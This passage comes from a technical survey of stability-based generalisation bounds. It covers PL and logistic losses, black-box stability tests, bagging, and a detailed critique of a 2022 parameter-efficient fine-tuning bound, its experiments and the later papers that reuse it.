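They also treat losses that satisfy only quadratic growth. If zero training loss is always attainable, they prove β₂ ≤ 2ρ√(M/(μn)), which shrinks only like 1/√n. The same assumptions give a bound that shrinks like 1/n. Let G be the loss at z_i of a model v that fits the other examples exactly. The full training loss at v is G/n, so by quadratic growth v lies within √(2G/(μn)) of a model that fits all n examples. Since the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, G ≤ ρ√(2G/(μn)), and so G ≤ 2ρ²/(μn). For ρ = M = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002, while theirs is 0.063.

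### Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the whole training loss at each step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient at one randomly chosen example. The theorem depends only on how close an algorithm gets to a minimum, so both have the same stability under PL once they have run long enough.

Charles and Papailiopoulos calculate how long training must run, but they require the training loss to come only within order ρ²/(μn) of its minimum. With that tolerance, their own bound gives a stability of order 1/√n. To reach 1/n, the loss must come within order ρ²/(μn²). Gradient descent shrinks the excess loss by a constant factor at each step, so this only doubles the logarithm of n in its step count. SGD with a fixed step size γ stalls at an excess loss of order γρ²/μ, so γ has to be of order 1/n². The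 number of steps then grows like n² ln n, whereas their table gives n.

Outside PL the two algorithms can differ. Charles and Papailiopoulos use the loss (w²x² + wx − y)² for a single number w. All but one of the examples (x, y) are split evenly between (−1, 1) and (−1/2, 1), and the last has y = 0. The training loss has two basins separated by a peak near w = 0.598, and a tiny change in the last example's x can shift the peak slightly either way. If gradient descent starts between the two positions of the peak, it ends in a different basin for each version of the sample. The loss at (−1/2, 1) is 1.28 in one basin and 0.28 in the other, so replacing one example changes it by about 1, however large n is.

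SGD starting at the same point with step size 1 almost always draws one of the shared examples first. The slope at the starting point is about ±0.486, so the first step moves w well away from the peak, to about 1.08 or 0.11. SGD then reaches the same basin on both versions of the sample. The outcomes differ only if SGD draws the final example first, which has probability 1/n, so the expected change in loss is of order 1/n.

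The contrast depends heavily on the starting point. Changing one of the n examples can move the peak only by a distance of order 1/n, so gradient descent goes wrong only if it starts in an interval about that wide. If it started at a random point between 0 and 1, its expected change on these samples would also be of order 1/n.

### Logistic regression

Arsov and colleagues applied the curvature idea to logistic regression, with and without a penalty. They write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², and the values of λ in this part follow theirs. For inputs no longer than Q, and a loss that changes by at most τ times the change in the prediction, they state

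β₁, β₂ ≤ 2ρ_sum τQ/(λn)

where ρ_sum is the Lipschitz constant of the summed objective, whose growth with n cancels the 1/n. With Q = τ = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the losses alone can make it 10,000, and the bound is then 20.

The one-example argument replaces ρ_sum with Q, the Lipschitz constant of the logistic loss on one example. The bound becomes 2τQ²/(λn), or 0.002 with the same numbers.

When there is no penalty, Arsov and colleagues replace λ with the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the fitted parameters. The one-example argument does not work for this version, because the logistic loss flattens out away from the minimum. Suppose 100 examples all have x = 1, and 99 of them have label 1 and one has label 0. The fitted probability is 0.99, so w = ln 99 = 4.6 and the Hessian is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The repaired formula gives a bound of 2.02 on the change in the loss. If we delete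 the example with label 0, however, the training loss keeps falling as w grows, so there is no minimiser, and the loss at the deleted example grows without limit. The eigenvalue at one point is enough only if another condition controls the curvature between u and v.

They also derive their generalisation bounds by substituting hypothesis and pointwise hypothesis stability into Bousquet and Elisseeff's McDiarmid-based bound, which needs uniform stability. This is harmless with a penalty, since the stability proof holds for every sample, but invalid without one, because some samples give Λ_min = 0. In addition, they write τ where the bound needs M, the largest possible loss. For Q = 1 and λ = 0.1, M is about 3.7 and τ is 1.

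They make the same substitution for decision trees, taking 1/v as the stability of a tree with v leaves. In arguing for 1/v, they overlook that deleting an example can change the splits, and they give no separate argument for the pointwise version. In their experiment, the pointwise value for trees with 8 leaves was 0.90, whereas 1/v is 0.125.

### Measuring stability

That experiment also gave the pointwise values for L2-regularised logistic regression. Their average over ten trials fell from 0.1405 at λ = 0.01 to 0.0202 at λ = 2. Arsov and colleagues drew ten independent Gaussian features for each of the 20 examples and set the label to 1 if the sum of their squares exceeded its median, 9.34. Their 30 resampled training sets were bootstrap samples, each with 20 examples drawn with replacement from the original 20.

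The values are far too small to be β₂. In this model, which has no intercept, the predicted label depends only on the direction of x, while the true label depends only on its length. For independent Gaussian features, direction and length are independent, so every w misclassifies half of fresh examples. The expected leave-one-out error is then 1/2, so β₂ is at least 1/2 minus the expected training error. Under a strong penalty, w points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label, and misclassifies about 24% of the training examples. This means β₂ is at least 0.26, more than ten times the measured value. A weak penalty lets the model fit more of the labels, which makes β₂ larger.

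Bootstrap sampling explains part of the shortfall. A given example appears exactly once in only 38% of the samples. In the others it is absent, so there is nothing to delete, or duplicated, so deleting one copy leaves another. The published formula for the pointwise measure also can't have produced the reported values. It uses the model trained on the original data inside the average over bootstrap samples, so all 30 terms are equal, and the ten-trial average would have to be a multiple of 0.1.

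### Can data certify stability?

Even a better estimator would not give a guarantee. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) asked what any test could guarantee if it can run a learner on data sets of its choice but can't inspect the learner's workings. They call a learner stable if deleting one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new input by more than a tolerance t with probability at most q. The test has N labelled examples, and its probability of certifying an unstable learner as stable must be at most α for every such learner and every data distribution.

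The simplest test splits the data into N/n batches. It trains on each batch with and without one example, and it certifies the learner if few enough of the predictions change by more than t. Let q₀ be the true probability of such a change. Kim and Barber prove that no test certifies a stable learner with probability above

α((1 − q₀)/(1 − q))^(N/n)

and that the simple test reaches this limit when N/n is a small whole number. If N = n and α = q = 0.1, the limit is at most 0.11, barely better than certifying learners at random. Even a perfectly stable learner needs N = 22n before the test certifies it reliably.

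The proof alters the learner so that it behaves erratically whenever its training data contain a particular value y*, and alters the distribution so that y* is very rare. It makes y* just frequent enough that a batch of n examples contains no y* with probability just under (1 − q)/(1 − q₀), which makes the altered learner unstable. The probability that none of the N examples contains y* is about that value raised to the power N/n. When none does, the test behaves the same way on the altered learner as on the original, so a test that often certifies the original also certifies the altered one too often. Knowing that the learner returns only linear functions doesn't raise the limit, because the unpredictable part is the training procedure.

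This proof relies on a value that the test never tries, so it doesn't cover labels with only two values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to finite data and limited computing. If the test can pass only B examples to the learner over all its training runs, the same limit holds with B/n in the exponent. The limit from scarce data weakens only when B is comparable to the number of possible values, so that the test can try nearly all of them. That is easy for two labels but not for inputs, because there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. Unlabelled inputs do help with that part of the limit.

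Luo and Barber leave definitions based on the loss as an open question. For pointwise hypothesis stability with two classes and the 0–1 loss, the construction adapts easily if the inputs are continuous. Whenever a rare input x* is in the sample, the altered learner gives each training input the opposite of the label it would get if that example were deleted, so deletion always changes the loss at the deleted example. A test can therefore certify β₂ ≤ b with probability at most α((1 − β₂)/(1 − b))^(N/n), where N is now the total number of inputs the test has seen. The bound from pointwise hypothesis stability is informative at 95% confidence only if β₂ is below about 0.008. Reliably certifying that with α = 0.05 takes at least 373 times as many inputs as the model trains on. Anyone with that many labelled examples could estimate the true error directly on held-out data.

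These limits apply only to learners treated as black boxes. For an L2-regularised learner with a convex Lipschitz loss, the proof of stability needs no data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also use the learner's internal workings, following every gradient step to compute the region of possible parameters. Their method checks that this region is bounded instead of assuming it.

### Bagging as a stabiliser

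Another option is to change the learner so that it is stable by construction. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, analyse bagging for an arbitrary base method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Suppose each bag includes each training example with probability p, and the final prediction is the average over all possible bags. Then for every data set and every fixed input x, the fraction q of training examples whose deletion changes the prediction at x by more than t satisfies

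q ≤ p/(4n(1 − p)t²)

With n = 10,000 and p = 1/2, at most 5% of the examples can change the prediction by more than 0.023.

The proof is short if the bags include each example independently with probability p. Deleting example i means averaging only over the bags that omit it. This changes the prediction by the covariance between a bag's prediction and the indicator that the bag contains i, divided by 1 − p. The n indicators are uncorrelated and each has variance p(1 − p), so the squared covariances add up to at most p(1 − p) times the variance of a bag's prediction. That variance is at most 1/4, so the squared changes add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). If a fraction q of the examples each changed the prediction by more than t, the squared changes would add up to more than nqt², so q must be less than p/(4n(1 − p)t²).

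For a loss that changes by at most the change in the prediction, this gives β₁ ≤ ½√(p/(n(1 − p))), or 0.005 in the example. The 2005 result of Elisseeff and colleagues gives only 0.5 for a completely unstable base method with the same p. Soloff and colleagues also construct base methods that come within a constant factor of their guarantee, so without further assumptions it can be improved by at most a constant factor. Using finitely many bags adds a sampling error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of bags.

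In one of their simulations, the base method was logistic regression on 500 examples with 200 features and a very weak L2 penalty, equivalent to λ‖w‖² with λ = 0.0005. Deleting a single example often changed its predictions substantially. When predictions were averaged over 10,000 bags of 250 examples each, the changes were within the guarantee. With 1,000 examples, the base method was already about as stable as its bagged version.

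The guarantee covers a fixed input, but pointwise hypothesis stability measures the change at the deleted example, and Soloff and colleagues show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to that case. Suppose a base method predicts 1 at its training inputs and 0 everywhere else. A fraction p of the bags contain x_i, so the bagged prediction at x_i is p, and it drops to 0 when we delete x_i. The change is p at every training example, however large n is. So bagging guarantees only β₂ ≤ p for such a loss, and the training error of a model bagged with p = 1/2 can be badly misleading.

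The leave-one-out error is a better estimate, and bagging provides it without retraining. Averaging the models trained on bags that omit z_i gives the model trained without z_i. With β₁ = 0.005 and a loss between 0 and 1, the hypothesis stability bound puts this estimate within 0.55 of the true error at 95% confidence. For n = 1,000,000, the figure is 0.17.

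## 2022–2025: the smallest-eigenvalue bound for fine-tuned neural networks

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on data for a particular task. Many methods tune only a small part of the network, which saves storage when there are many tasks and often works as well as tuning all of it. In *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zihao Fu and five co-authors tried to explain this with pointwise hypothesis stability. They argued that tuning few parameters works like an L2 penalty centred on the pretrained parameters, and that the penalty makes the model stable. Their argument relies on a lemma about penalised training and a derivation meant to show that tuning a fraction p of the parameters is equivalent to a penalty of weight 1 − p. The lemma is sound for a loss that is nearly quadratic around the solution. The derivation fails, though several later papers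 reuse its result.

### The lemma and its proof

Let u minimise F_S, the training loss plus λ‖w − w0‖², and let v minimise the same objective without z_i. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss at u, and Λ_min its smallest eigenvalue. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, Λ_min is not negative and v is close to u, the lemma states that

β₂ ≤ 2ρ²/((Λ_min + 2λ)n)

The proof follows Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's, except that a Taylor expansion replaces convexity. The gradient of F_S is zero at u, so to second order

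F_S(v) − F_S(u) = ½(v − u)ᵀ(H + 2λI)(v − u) ≥ ½(Λ_min + 2λ)‖v − u‖²

Since v is optimal without z_i, the left side is at most (ℓ(v; z_i) − ℓ(u; z_i))/n, as in the convex case. The Lipschitz assumption bounds this by ρ‖v − u‖/n. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖v − u‖ ≤ 2ρ/((Λ_min + 2λ)n)

and using the Lipschitz assumption once more gives the lemma. Like the convex bound, it also holds at fresh examples, so the generalisation bound with the constant 12 applies.

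In the earlier squared-loss example, where Λ_min = 1, the curvature of the data lowers the one-objective bound on the change in loss from 0.336 to 0.056.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof omits the remainder from its Taylor expansion. If the Hessian changes by at most κ times the distance moved, the expansion can be wrong by up to κ‖v − u‖³/6. With μ = Λ_min + 2λ, the lemma still holds with twice the constant if ‖v − u‖ ≤ 3μ/(2κ). But the proof uses the expansion to bound ‖v − u‖, so it assumes, rather than proves, that v is close enough to u for the expansion to hold. Later work found conditions under which this closeness follows from the other assumptions.

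The assumption matters because a non-convex loss can have several local minima. Let w be a single number, ℓ(w; z) = (w² − 1)² − 0.1zw + 1, λ = 0.1 and w0 = 0. The penalised objective has one local minimum near w = 1 and another near w = −1, and the sign of Σz_j determines which is lower. Suppose z is 1 for 49 examples, −1 for 51 and 3 for one. The sum is 1, so the minimiser is 0.97. If we delete the example with z = 3, the sum becomes −2 and the minimiser jumps to −0.97. The loss at the deleted example rises by 0.58. The total curvature at u is 7.6, so the lemma's formula gives 0.009.

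Even rare jumps of this kind can matter. Pointwise hypothesis stability is an average over samples, so if v lands in a distant valley with probability q, the jumps can add up to qM to β₂. With n = 250, λ = 1, ρ = M = 1 and Λ_min = 0, the lemma gives 0.004, and a 1% chance of a jump could add 0.01.

For fine-tuned networks, the paper argues that u and v are close because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, citing a 2020 study by Radiya-Dixit and Wang. If u and v both lie within a distance D of w0, they lie within 2D of each other. This bounds the change in loss by 2ρD, which has no factor of 1/n. The lemma needs a much stronger kind of closeness than the study supports.

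The condition that Λ_min is not negative is also doubtful. Fu and co-authors justify it by saying that the trained model is optimal. But the trained model minimises the penalised objective, which guarantees only that Λ_min ≥ −2λ. For example, if the training loss is 1 + cos w, with w0 = 0 and λ = 0.51, the penalised minimum is w = 0, where Λ_min = −1 and the total curvature is 0.02. Assuming that Λ_min ≥ 0 would give a curvature of at least 1.02 and a bound 51 times too small.

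Λ_min also varies from sample to sample. The proof bounds the change in loss for each sample using that sample's own Λ_min, and β₂ averages over samples. The average of 1/(Λ_min + 2λ) can be much larger than its value at the average Λ_min. For example, if 2λ = 0.01 and Λ_min is 1 on 90% of samples and 0 on the rest, the average is 10.9, but using the average Λ_min gives 1.1. A bound with a single Λ_min would have to use the smallest value over all samples.

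For large networks, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero or close to it. With squared loss and one output, the Hessian of a network with d parameters that fits n examples exactly has rank at most n, so at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero. RoBERTa-base, the language model in the paper's experiments, has about 125 million parameters, and the largest of the seven tasks has about 8,500 training examples.

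With the popular method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the training loss has flat directions however much data there is. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product unchanged, so the loss is constant along a curve through any solution, and Λ_min = 0 at every minimum of the training loss. The lemma's bound then reduces to ρ²/(λn), the one-objective bound for convex losses, and all the stability comes from the penalty.

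### From tuning a fraction to a penalty

Ordinary partial fine-tuning holds most parameters at their pretrained values and trains the rest without a penalty. The derivation starts by writing this as minimising the training loss subject to the squared movement of the frozen parameters being zero. To cover LoRA and adapters (small new layers inserted into the network), Fu and co-authors treat the enlarged network as the pretrained model. The added parts initially have no effect on the output, so training them counts as tuning a fraction of the enlarged network's parameters.

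The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the constraint with a penalty c times the squared movement of the frozen parameters, where c can be arbitrarily large. If we set c = 1 instead, the minimum of the penalised problem can only be lower than that of the constrained one. The derivation then averages this penalty over random choices of which parameters to freeze. Each parameter is frozen with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty is (1 − p)‖w − w0‖². Putting λ = 1 − p into the lemma gives

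β₂ ≤ 2ρ²/((Λ_min + 2(1 − p))n)

and the bound on the true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 24Mρ²/(Λ_min + 2(1 − p)))/(2nδ))

The inequality relates the minimum values of the constrained and penalised problems, but stability depends on the parameters at which those minimums occur, which can be completely different. The choice c = 1 is also arbitrary, since the inequality holds for any c ≥ 0. With a general c, the denominator becomes Λ_min + 2c(1 − p), so the bound on β₂ goes to zero as c grows, and the same reasoning would prove that every partly tuned model is perfectly stable.

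Averaging over random choices makes things worse because it spreads a moderate penalty over all the parameters, whereas in a real run the frozen parameters can't move and the tuned ones have no penalty.

The bound for partial tuning can fail even when every assumption of the lemma holds. In one example, the model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the loss is ½(0.1w₁ − z)², where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Tuning starts from w0 = 0 with w₂ frozen, so p = ½. The loss is exactly quadratic, and Λ_min = 0 because w₂ has no effect. Both 0.1w₁ and z lie between −1 and 1, so we can take ρ = 0.2. For n = 100 the formula gives β₂ ≤ 0.0008. The tuned model has w₁ = 10z̄, where z̄ is the sample mean, and deleting an example raises its loss on that example by 0.010 on average, more than 12 times the bound. The formula is correct for the penalised problem, but the solution to that problem, w₁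 = 0.099z̄, is not the model people train.

A correct bound for partial tuning would use the curvature in the tuned directions only. In the example this curvature is 0.01, which gives a valid bound of 2ρ²/(0.01n) = 0.08. Freezing parameters never lowers the smallest curvature, because the tuned directions are a subset of all directions. So sparsity can improve stability, but it does this by removing flat directions rather than adding a penalty. Tuning 0.5% of RoBERTa-base still means fitting more than 600,000 parameters to a few thousand examples at most, so flat directions remain.

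### What the bound amounts to

CommitmentBank, the smallest of the seven tasks, has 250 training examples. With n = 250, δ = 0.05, M = ρ = 1, p = 0.005 and Λ_min = 0, the bound on the true error is 0.72 above the training error. Fu and co-authors hold back a tenth of the examples to decide when to stop training, and with the remaining 225 the gap rises to 0.76. These figures are optimistic because they assume ρ = 1, where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the network's loss in all its parameters. The paper doesn't estimate ρ, and at n = 250 the gap is below 1 only if ρ is less than 1.41.

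When p = 0, nothing is tuned, so the model doesn't depend on the sample and its stability is exactly 0. The formula still gives β₂ ≤ ρ²/n and a gap of up to 0.72, while Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.077.

Fu and co-authors correctly note that the bound hardly changes once p is small. They attribute this to Λ_min dominating the denominator, but 2(1 − p) is largest when p is small, approaching 2 as p shrinks. The bound varies mainly when p is large. With Λ_min = 0, it is 0.72 at p = 0.005, 1.0 at p = 0.5, and infinite when all parameters are tuned (p = 1).

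### The experiments

Fu and co-authors fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on seven language-understanding tasks, ten times each with different random seeds. They compared full tuning with nine partial methods, most of which tuned 0.5% of the parameters. One method chose its 0.5% at random, BitFit tuned only the bias terms, and DiffPruning learned during training which parameters to tune. Their own method, SAM (Second-order Approximation Method), measures gradients for the first few hundred to 2,000 steps and then tunes the parameters with the largest ones. In a second set of runs, they trained each model on ten data sets, each missing a random 10% of the examples. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks and the average standard deviation.

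| Method | Share tuned | Different seeds | 10% of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 100% | 74.78 ± 2.60 | 74.81 ± 2.83 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 74.55 ± 2.46 | 74.83 ± 2.38 |
| BitFit | 0.09% | 74.31 ± 2.43 | 74.55 ± 2.86 |
| LoRA | 0.91% | 75.11 ± 2.24 | 75.46 ± 2.30 |
| Adapter | 0.72% | 76.03 ± 2.35 | 74.91 ± 2.79 |
| DiffPruning | 0.5% | 72.65 ± 3.57 | 72.44 ± 3.72 |
| SAM | 0.5% | 77.12 ± 1.51 | 76.40 ± 1.96 |

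SAM is the best method in both sets of runs, and its advantage over full tuning with different seeds is statistically significant on four of the seven tasks. But SAM, DiffPruning and random choice all tune the same share of the parameters, so the formula gives them the same bound. Their results differ because they tune different parameters, and the formula has no term for which parameters are tuned.

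Choosing which parameters to tune at random is the most direct test of sparsity. Fu and co-authors write that this outperforms full tuning, but its average across seeds is 0.23 points lower. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so the two methods are statistically indistinguishable.

The paper measures stability as the spread of test scores across runs. Changing the seed doesn't change the training data, so the spread across seeds doesn't measure the effect of deleting an example. The runs with 10% of the data removed are closer to pointwise hypothesis stability, but they still measure changes in the test score, which is Kearns and Ron's error stability. A model can have a steady test score while memorising its training data.

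Fu and co-authors also ranked the methods on each task by spread and by score, and found a rank correlation of 0.44. They took this as evidence that stability improves generalisation. At least part of the correlation has a simpler explanation, which is that occasional bad failures both lower a method's average score and increase its spread. On a paraphrase-recognition task, DiffPruning scored 78.79 ± 6.09, while full tuning scored 89.55 ± 0.81.

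They also varied the share of parameters that SAM tunes from 0.02% to 2%. On most tasks the spread shrank as the share fell, until the share became too small and both the training and test scores collapsed. As the share falls from 2% to 0.02%, 2(1 − p) rises only from 1.96 to 1.9996, and the bound for n = 250 falls only from 0.728 to 0.721, so this term can't explain an effect large enough to see in the scores. Testing the formula would require comparing shares such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and measuring the gap between training and test loss directly.

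The theory also assumes that training reaches a minimum of the objective, but the team ended each run when the score on held-out data stopped improving.

### A second analysis, without a penalty

Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, dropped the penalty and followed gradient descent from the pretrained parameters w0. Their measure is the average distance between the parameters learned with and without one example, which bounds the change in loss once we multiply it by ρ. Suppose each example's loss is ρ-Lipschitz, smooth with constant s, zero at a shared solution w*, and has curvature at least μ > 0 there in every direction. With step size 1/s, they bound the distance by

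√(2ρ‖w0 − w*‖/s) / (n((1 − μ/s)^(−1/4) − 1))

The proof compares gradient descent on the two samples. A step on a shared example never moves the two sets of parameters further apart, so only the deleted example separates them, by at most 1/(sn) times the norm of its gradient at each step. Because the loss is smooth, that gradient is small when the loss is small. The loss shrinks geometrically during training, so the separations add up to a finite total. Unlike the bound for penalised learners, this one depends on w0 and is tighter when the pretrained model starts near the solution.

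The assumptions imply that the final distance between the two runs is zero, even without the theorem. If every example's loss is zero at w* and curves upwards in every direction, w* is the only minimiser for each example on its own, so both runs converge to w* whichever example is deleted. The bound is also loose during training. With ρ = s = ‖w0 − w*‖ = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 250, it is 2.25, but the runs are never more than 2 apart because both start at a distance of 1 from w* and only get closer to it. The curvature assumption is also unrealistic, because no single example can constrain every direction in a network with millions of parameters.

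A second theorem covers the case where only the last, linear layer is trained. If a plane separates the two classes, its weights grow without limit, so Fu and colleagues compare their directions instead. For t training steps, the bound contains a constant times log log t/log t, plus a term that shrinks as n and the margin between the classes grow. The first term falls very slowly with more training, since log log t/log t is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million.

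They derived three remedies from the two theorems: a term in the loss that pushes the classes apart, an average over 50 output layers, and extra pretraining on the task's inputs without the labels. On 11 tasks with ten seeds each, these lowered the average spread of scores from 2.61 to 2.04, 2.10 and 2.17 respectively. Average scores hardly changed, except that averaging over 50 output layers raised them by 0.9 points. The remedies may well be useful, but the spread is again across random seeds, whereas the theorem for full fine-tuning describes gradient descent on the whole training set from a fixed starting point, which has no randomness.

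### Later papers that reuse the bound

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, applied the lemma to a version of LoRA that randomly sets rows and columns of the two matrices to zero during training. If the dropout rate is q, an entry of the product is zero with probability 2q − q², and the denominator of their bound is Λ_min + 2λ(2q − q²).

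Lin and colleagues start their derivation from the constraint that the expected squared size of the dropped entries is zero. Since every entry has some chance of being dropped, this forces every entry to be zero, which means no fine-tuning takes place. They also leave λ arbitrary, so the bound can be as small as one likes. The method still improved results. On eight language tasks with DeBERTaV3-base, dropout combined with averaging over several random masks at test time raised the mean score from 88.50 to 89.54. As the dropout rate rose, performance improved and then declined, which Lin and colleagues take as support for their theory, though almost any account of regularisation predicts the same pattern.

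*LoRA²* (2024) and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Deconvolution in Subspace* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) quote the 2022 bound, in nearly the same words, to argue that sparser tuning is more stable. Both cite Bindel and colleagues (2002), a paper on computing rotations in numerical linear algebra, for the definition of pointwise hypothesis stability. The intended citation was presumably Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002).

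The bound can't explain why these methods outperform LoRA. On DeBERTaV3-base, which has 184 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues tune 24,000 parameters and get an average score of 88.73, while LoRA tunes 170,000 and gets 87.23. The values of 2(1 − p) for the two methods differ by only 0.08%.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, adapted the formula for image classifiers meant to work on kinds of images missing from the training data, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs and paintings. Their denominator keeps 2(1 − p) but replaces Λ_min with a lower bound on the size of the training loss's gradient. They use the new formula to argue for tuning the parameters whose gradients are large for every kind of training image.

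The proof requires the penalised objective to rise from its minimum at least in proportion to the distance moved. A smooth objective can't do this, because it is flat at its minimum. For example, the penalty λw² is smaller than 2λ|w| whenever 0 < |w| < 2. The gradient at the trained model is also zero for any parameter tuned to a minimum, so the term that replaces Λ_min vanishes.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the best share of parameters was between 0.01% and 0.1% on four image datasets and 20% on the fifth, where their method made its largest gain over the best competing method. The bound is always lower for a smaller share, but it covers only the generalisation gap, and a larger share can lower the training error.

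An explicit penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters avoids the faulty derivation, because the user chooses its strength λ. In the derivation for partial tuning, the share of parameters tuned determines the weight 1 − p, so it can't be adjusted to the data. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies an explicit penalty and proves that a strong enough λ keeps the tuned parameters near the pretrained ones. The required strength depends on the smoothness of the network and the error of the pretrained model. A large λ such as 50 can hurt performance, because the parameters can't move far enough to learn the task.

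*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with several variants of LoRA for an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning had the smallest generalisation gap, although the 2022 formula gives it the largest bound. It also had the worst test accuracy.

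## 2025–2026: rigorous local bounds, and bounds that use every eigenvalue

The lemma behind the 2022 fine-tuning bound uses the curvature Λ_min + 2λ at the trained parameters u. It assumes that v, the solution after removing one training example, lies close to u. For convex losses we can prove this, provided the curvature doesn't decrease too quickly around u.

### How far the solution can move

Let μ = Λ_min + 2λ, and suppose the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most κ times the distance moved. The slope of F_S along the straight line from u to v is 0 at u. The curvature at distance s from u is at least μ − κs, so the slope at distance t is at least μt − κt²/2. At v the slope is at most ρ/n, as in Sutherland's proof.

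Since F_S is convex, its slope never falls along the line. By distance μ/κ it has reached at least μ²/(2κ). If n > 2κρ/μ², that is more than ρ/n, so v must come earlier. Solving μt − κt²/2 ≤ ρ/n then gives

‖v − u‖ ≤ (μ/κ)(1 − √(1 − 2κρ/(nμ²)))

The right-hand side is ρ/(nμ) plus a term of order 1/n², and it never exceeds 2ρ/(nμ). So for a convex loss with a Lipschitz Hessian, the 2022 lemma is correct when n exceeds 2κρ/μ².

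Without convexity, the same steps show only that F_{S∖i} has some local minimum this close to u. Retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum, as in the example with two valleys.

Asi, Duchi and Talwar (2025), in *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, proved bounds of this kind for differential privacy. A differentially private method adds random noise to a published estimate so that nobody can tell whether the data included a particular person's record. The noise has to match the distance that one record can move the estimate, so a smaller proven distance means a more accurate publication. They replace an example instead of deleting it, which brings in two gradients. Their condition is

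Λ_min + 2λ ≥ max(3G/n, √(12ρκ/n))

where G is the largest curvature of any single example's loss. The solution then moves by at most

2ρ/(n(Λ_min + 2λ)) + a term of order 1/n²

or about 2ρ/(nΛ_min) without a penalty. (They write G0 for ρ, the bound on the gradient.) The proof has two stages. Comparing the values of the two objectives first shows that the new minimiser exists and lies within 12ρ/(nμ) of the old one. A Taylor expansion of the gradient around u then sharpens the constant from 12 to 2. The expansion's error is at most κ times the distance moved, so the distance appears on both sides of an inequality, which they solve.

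### Logistic loss

A Lipschitz Hessian limits the absolute change in curvature, which is a crude tool when the curvature is tiny to begin with. For logistic loss we can limit the relative change. Write h(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and p = 1/(1 + eᵗ). Then h″ = p(1 − p), and the third derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) up to sign, so it is never larger than h″. It follows that

e^(−|s|) h″(t) ≤ h″(t + s) ≤ e^(|s|) h″(t)

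Asi and colleagues call a convex function h quasi-self-concordant if, for some fixed function φ, h″(t + s) lies between (1 − φ(|s|))h″(t) and (1 + φ(|s|))h″(t) for all t and s. Logistic loss satisfies this with φ(s) = eˢ − 1.

Take inputs of length at most 1, so that ρ = 1, and no penalty. Moving the parameters a distance t changes each prediction by at most t, so the curvature is still at least e^(−t)Λ_min. The slope at distance t is then at least Λ_min(1 − e^(−t)), and the argument above gives

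‖v − u‖ ≤ −ln(1 − 1/(nΛ_min)) whenever nΛ_min > 1

In the earlier logistic example, with 99% of the labels equal to 1 and the rest 0, Λ_min was 0.0099. With 100 examples, nΛ_min is 0.99, so the condition correctly fails, since one deletion could leave no minimiser. With 200 examples, deleting one of the two examples labelled 0 moves the solution by ln 2 = 0.693, and the bound is 0.703. With 10,000 examples, the solution moves by 0.01005 and the bound is 0.01015. The version with a Lipschitz Hessian requires almost 2,000 examples.

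The published condition for logistic regression has larger constants. With inputs of length at most 1, it requires Λ_min + 4λ to be at least about 20/n, and the distance is then at most 3/(n(Λ_min + 2λ)). Quasi-self-concordance helps most in high dimensions. If each of d inputs lies between −1 and 1 and Λ_min stays constant, the analysis by Asi and colleagues requires n to grow like d² with a Lipschitz Hessian but only like d with quasi-self-concordance.

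In practice the method must also keep Λ_min private, since it is computed from the records, and this takes a lot of data. In simulations the method could not certify any positive curvature with 160 or fewer examples per parameter. On census data with 17 parameters, it began to outperform a simpler private method at around 400,000 records. Anyone who only wants a stability bound can compute Λ_min directly.

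To bound β₂ for a convex ρ-Lipschitz loss, we can fall back on the penalty for samples with little curvature. If Λ_min + 2λ is below some level μ₀ with probability q, and n is at least 2κρ/μ₀², then

β₂ ≤ 2ρ²/(μ₀n) + q · ρ²/(2λn)

With ρ = 1, λ = 0.001, μ₀ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, this is 9/n. The penalty alone gives 500/n.

### Every direction at once

The smallest eigenvalue describes the worst case, in which an example pulls the parameters exactly along the flattest direction. Most examples don't. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss at z_i, evaluated at u. The gradient of F_S is zero there, so the gradient of F_{S∖i} is −g_i/n. Near u the objective is almost quadratic with Hessian H + 2λI, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and I is the identity matrix, so its minimum is at

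v ≈ u + (1/n)(H + 2λI)⁻¹g_i

Moving from u to v raises the loss at z_i by about g_iᵀ(v − u), which is

(1/n) · g_iᵀ(H + 2λI)⁻¹g_i

In the coordinates of the Hessian's eigenvectors, this is the sum of g_ij²/(Λ_j + 2λ), divided by n, so each squared component of the gradient is divided by the curvature in its own direction. Replacing every curvature with the smallest one gives the upper bound ρ²/((Λ_min + 2λ)n), which is half the value in the 2022 lemma. Under the conditions above, the terms this formula omits are of order 1/n².

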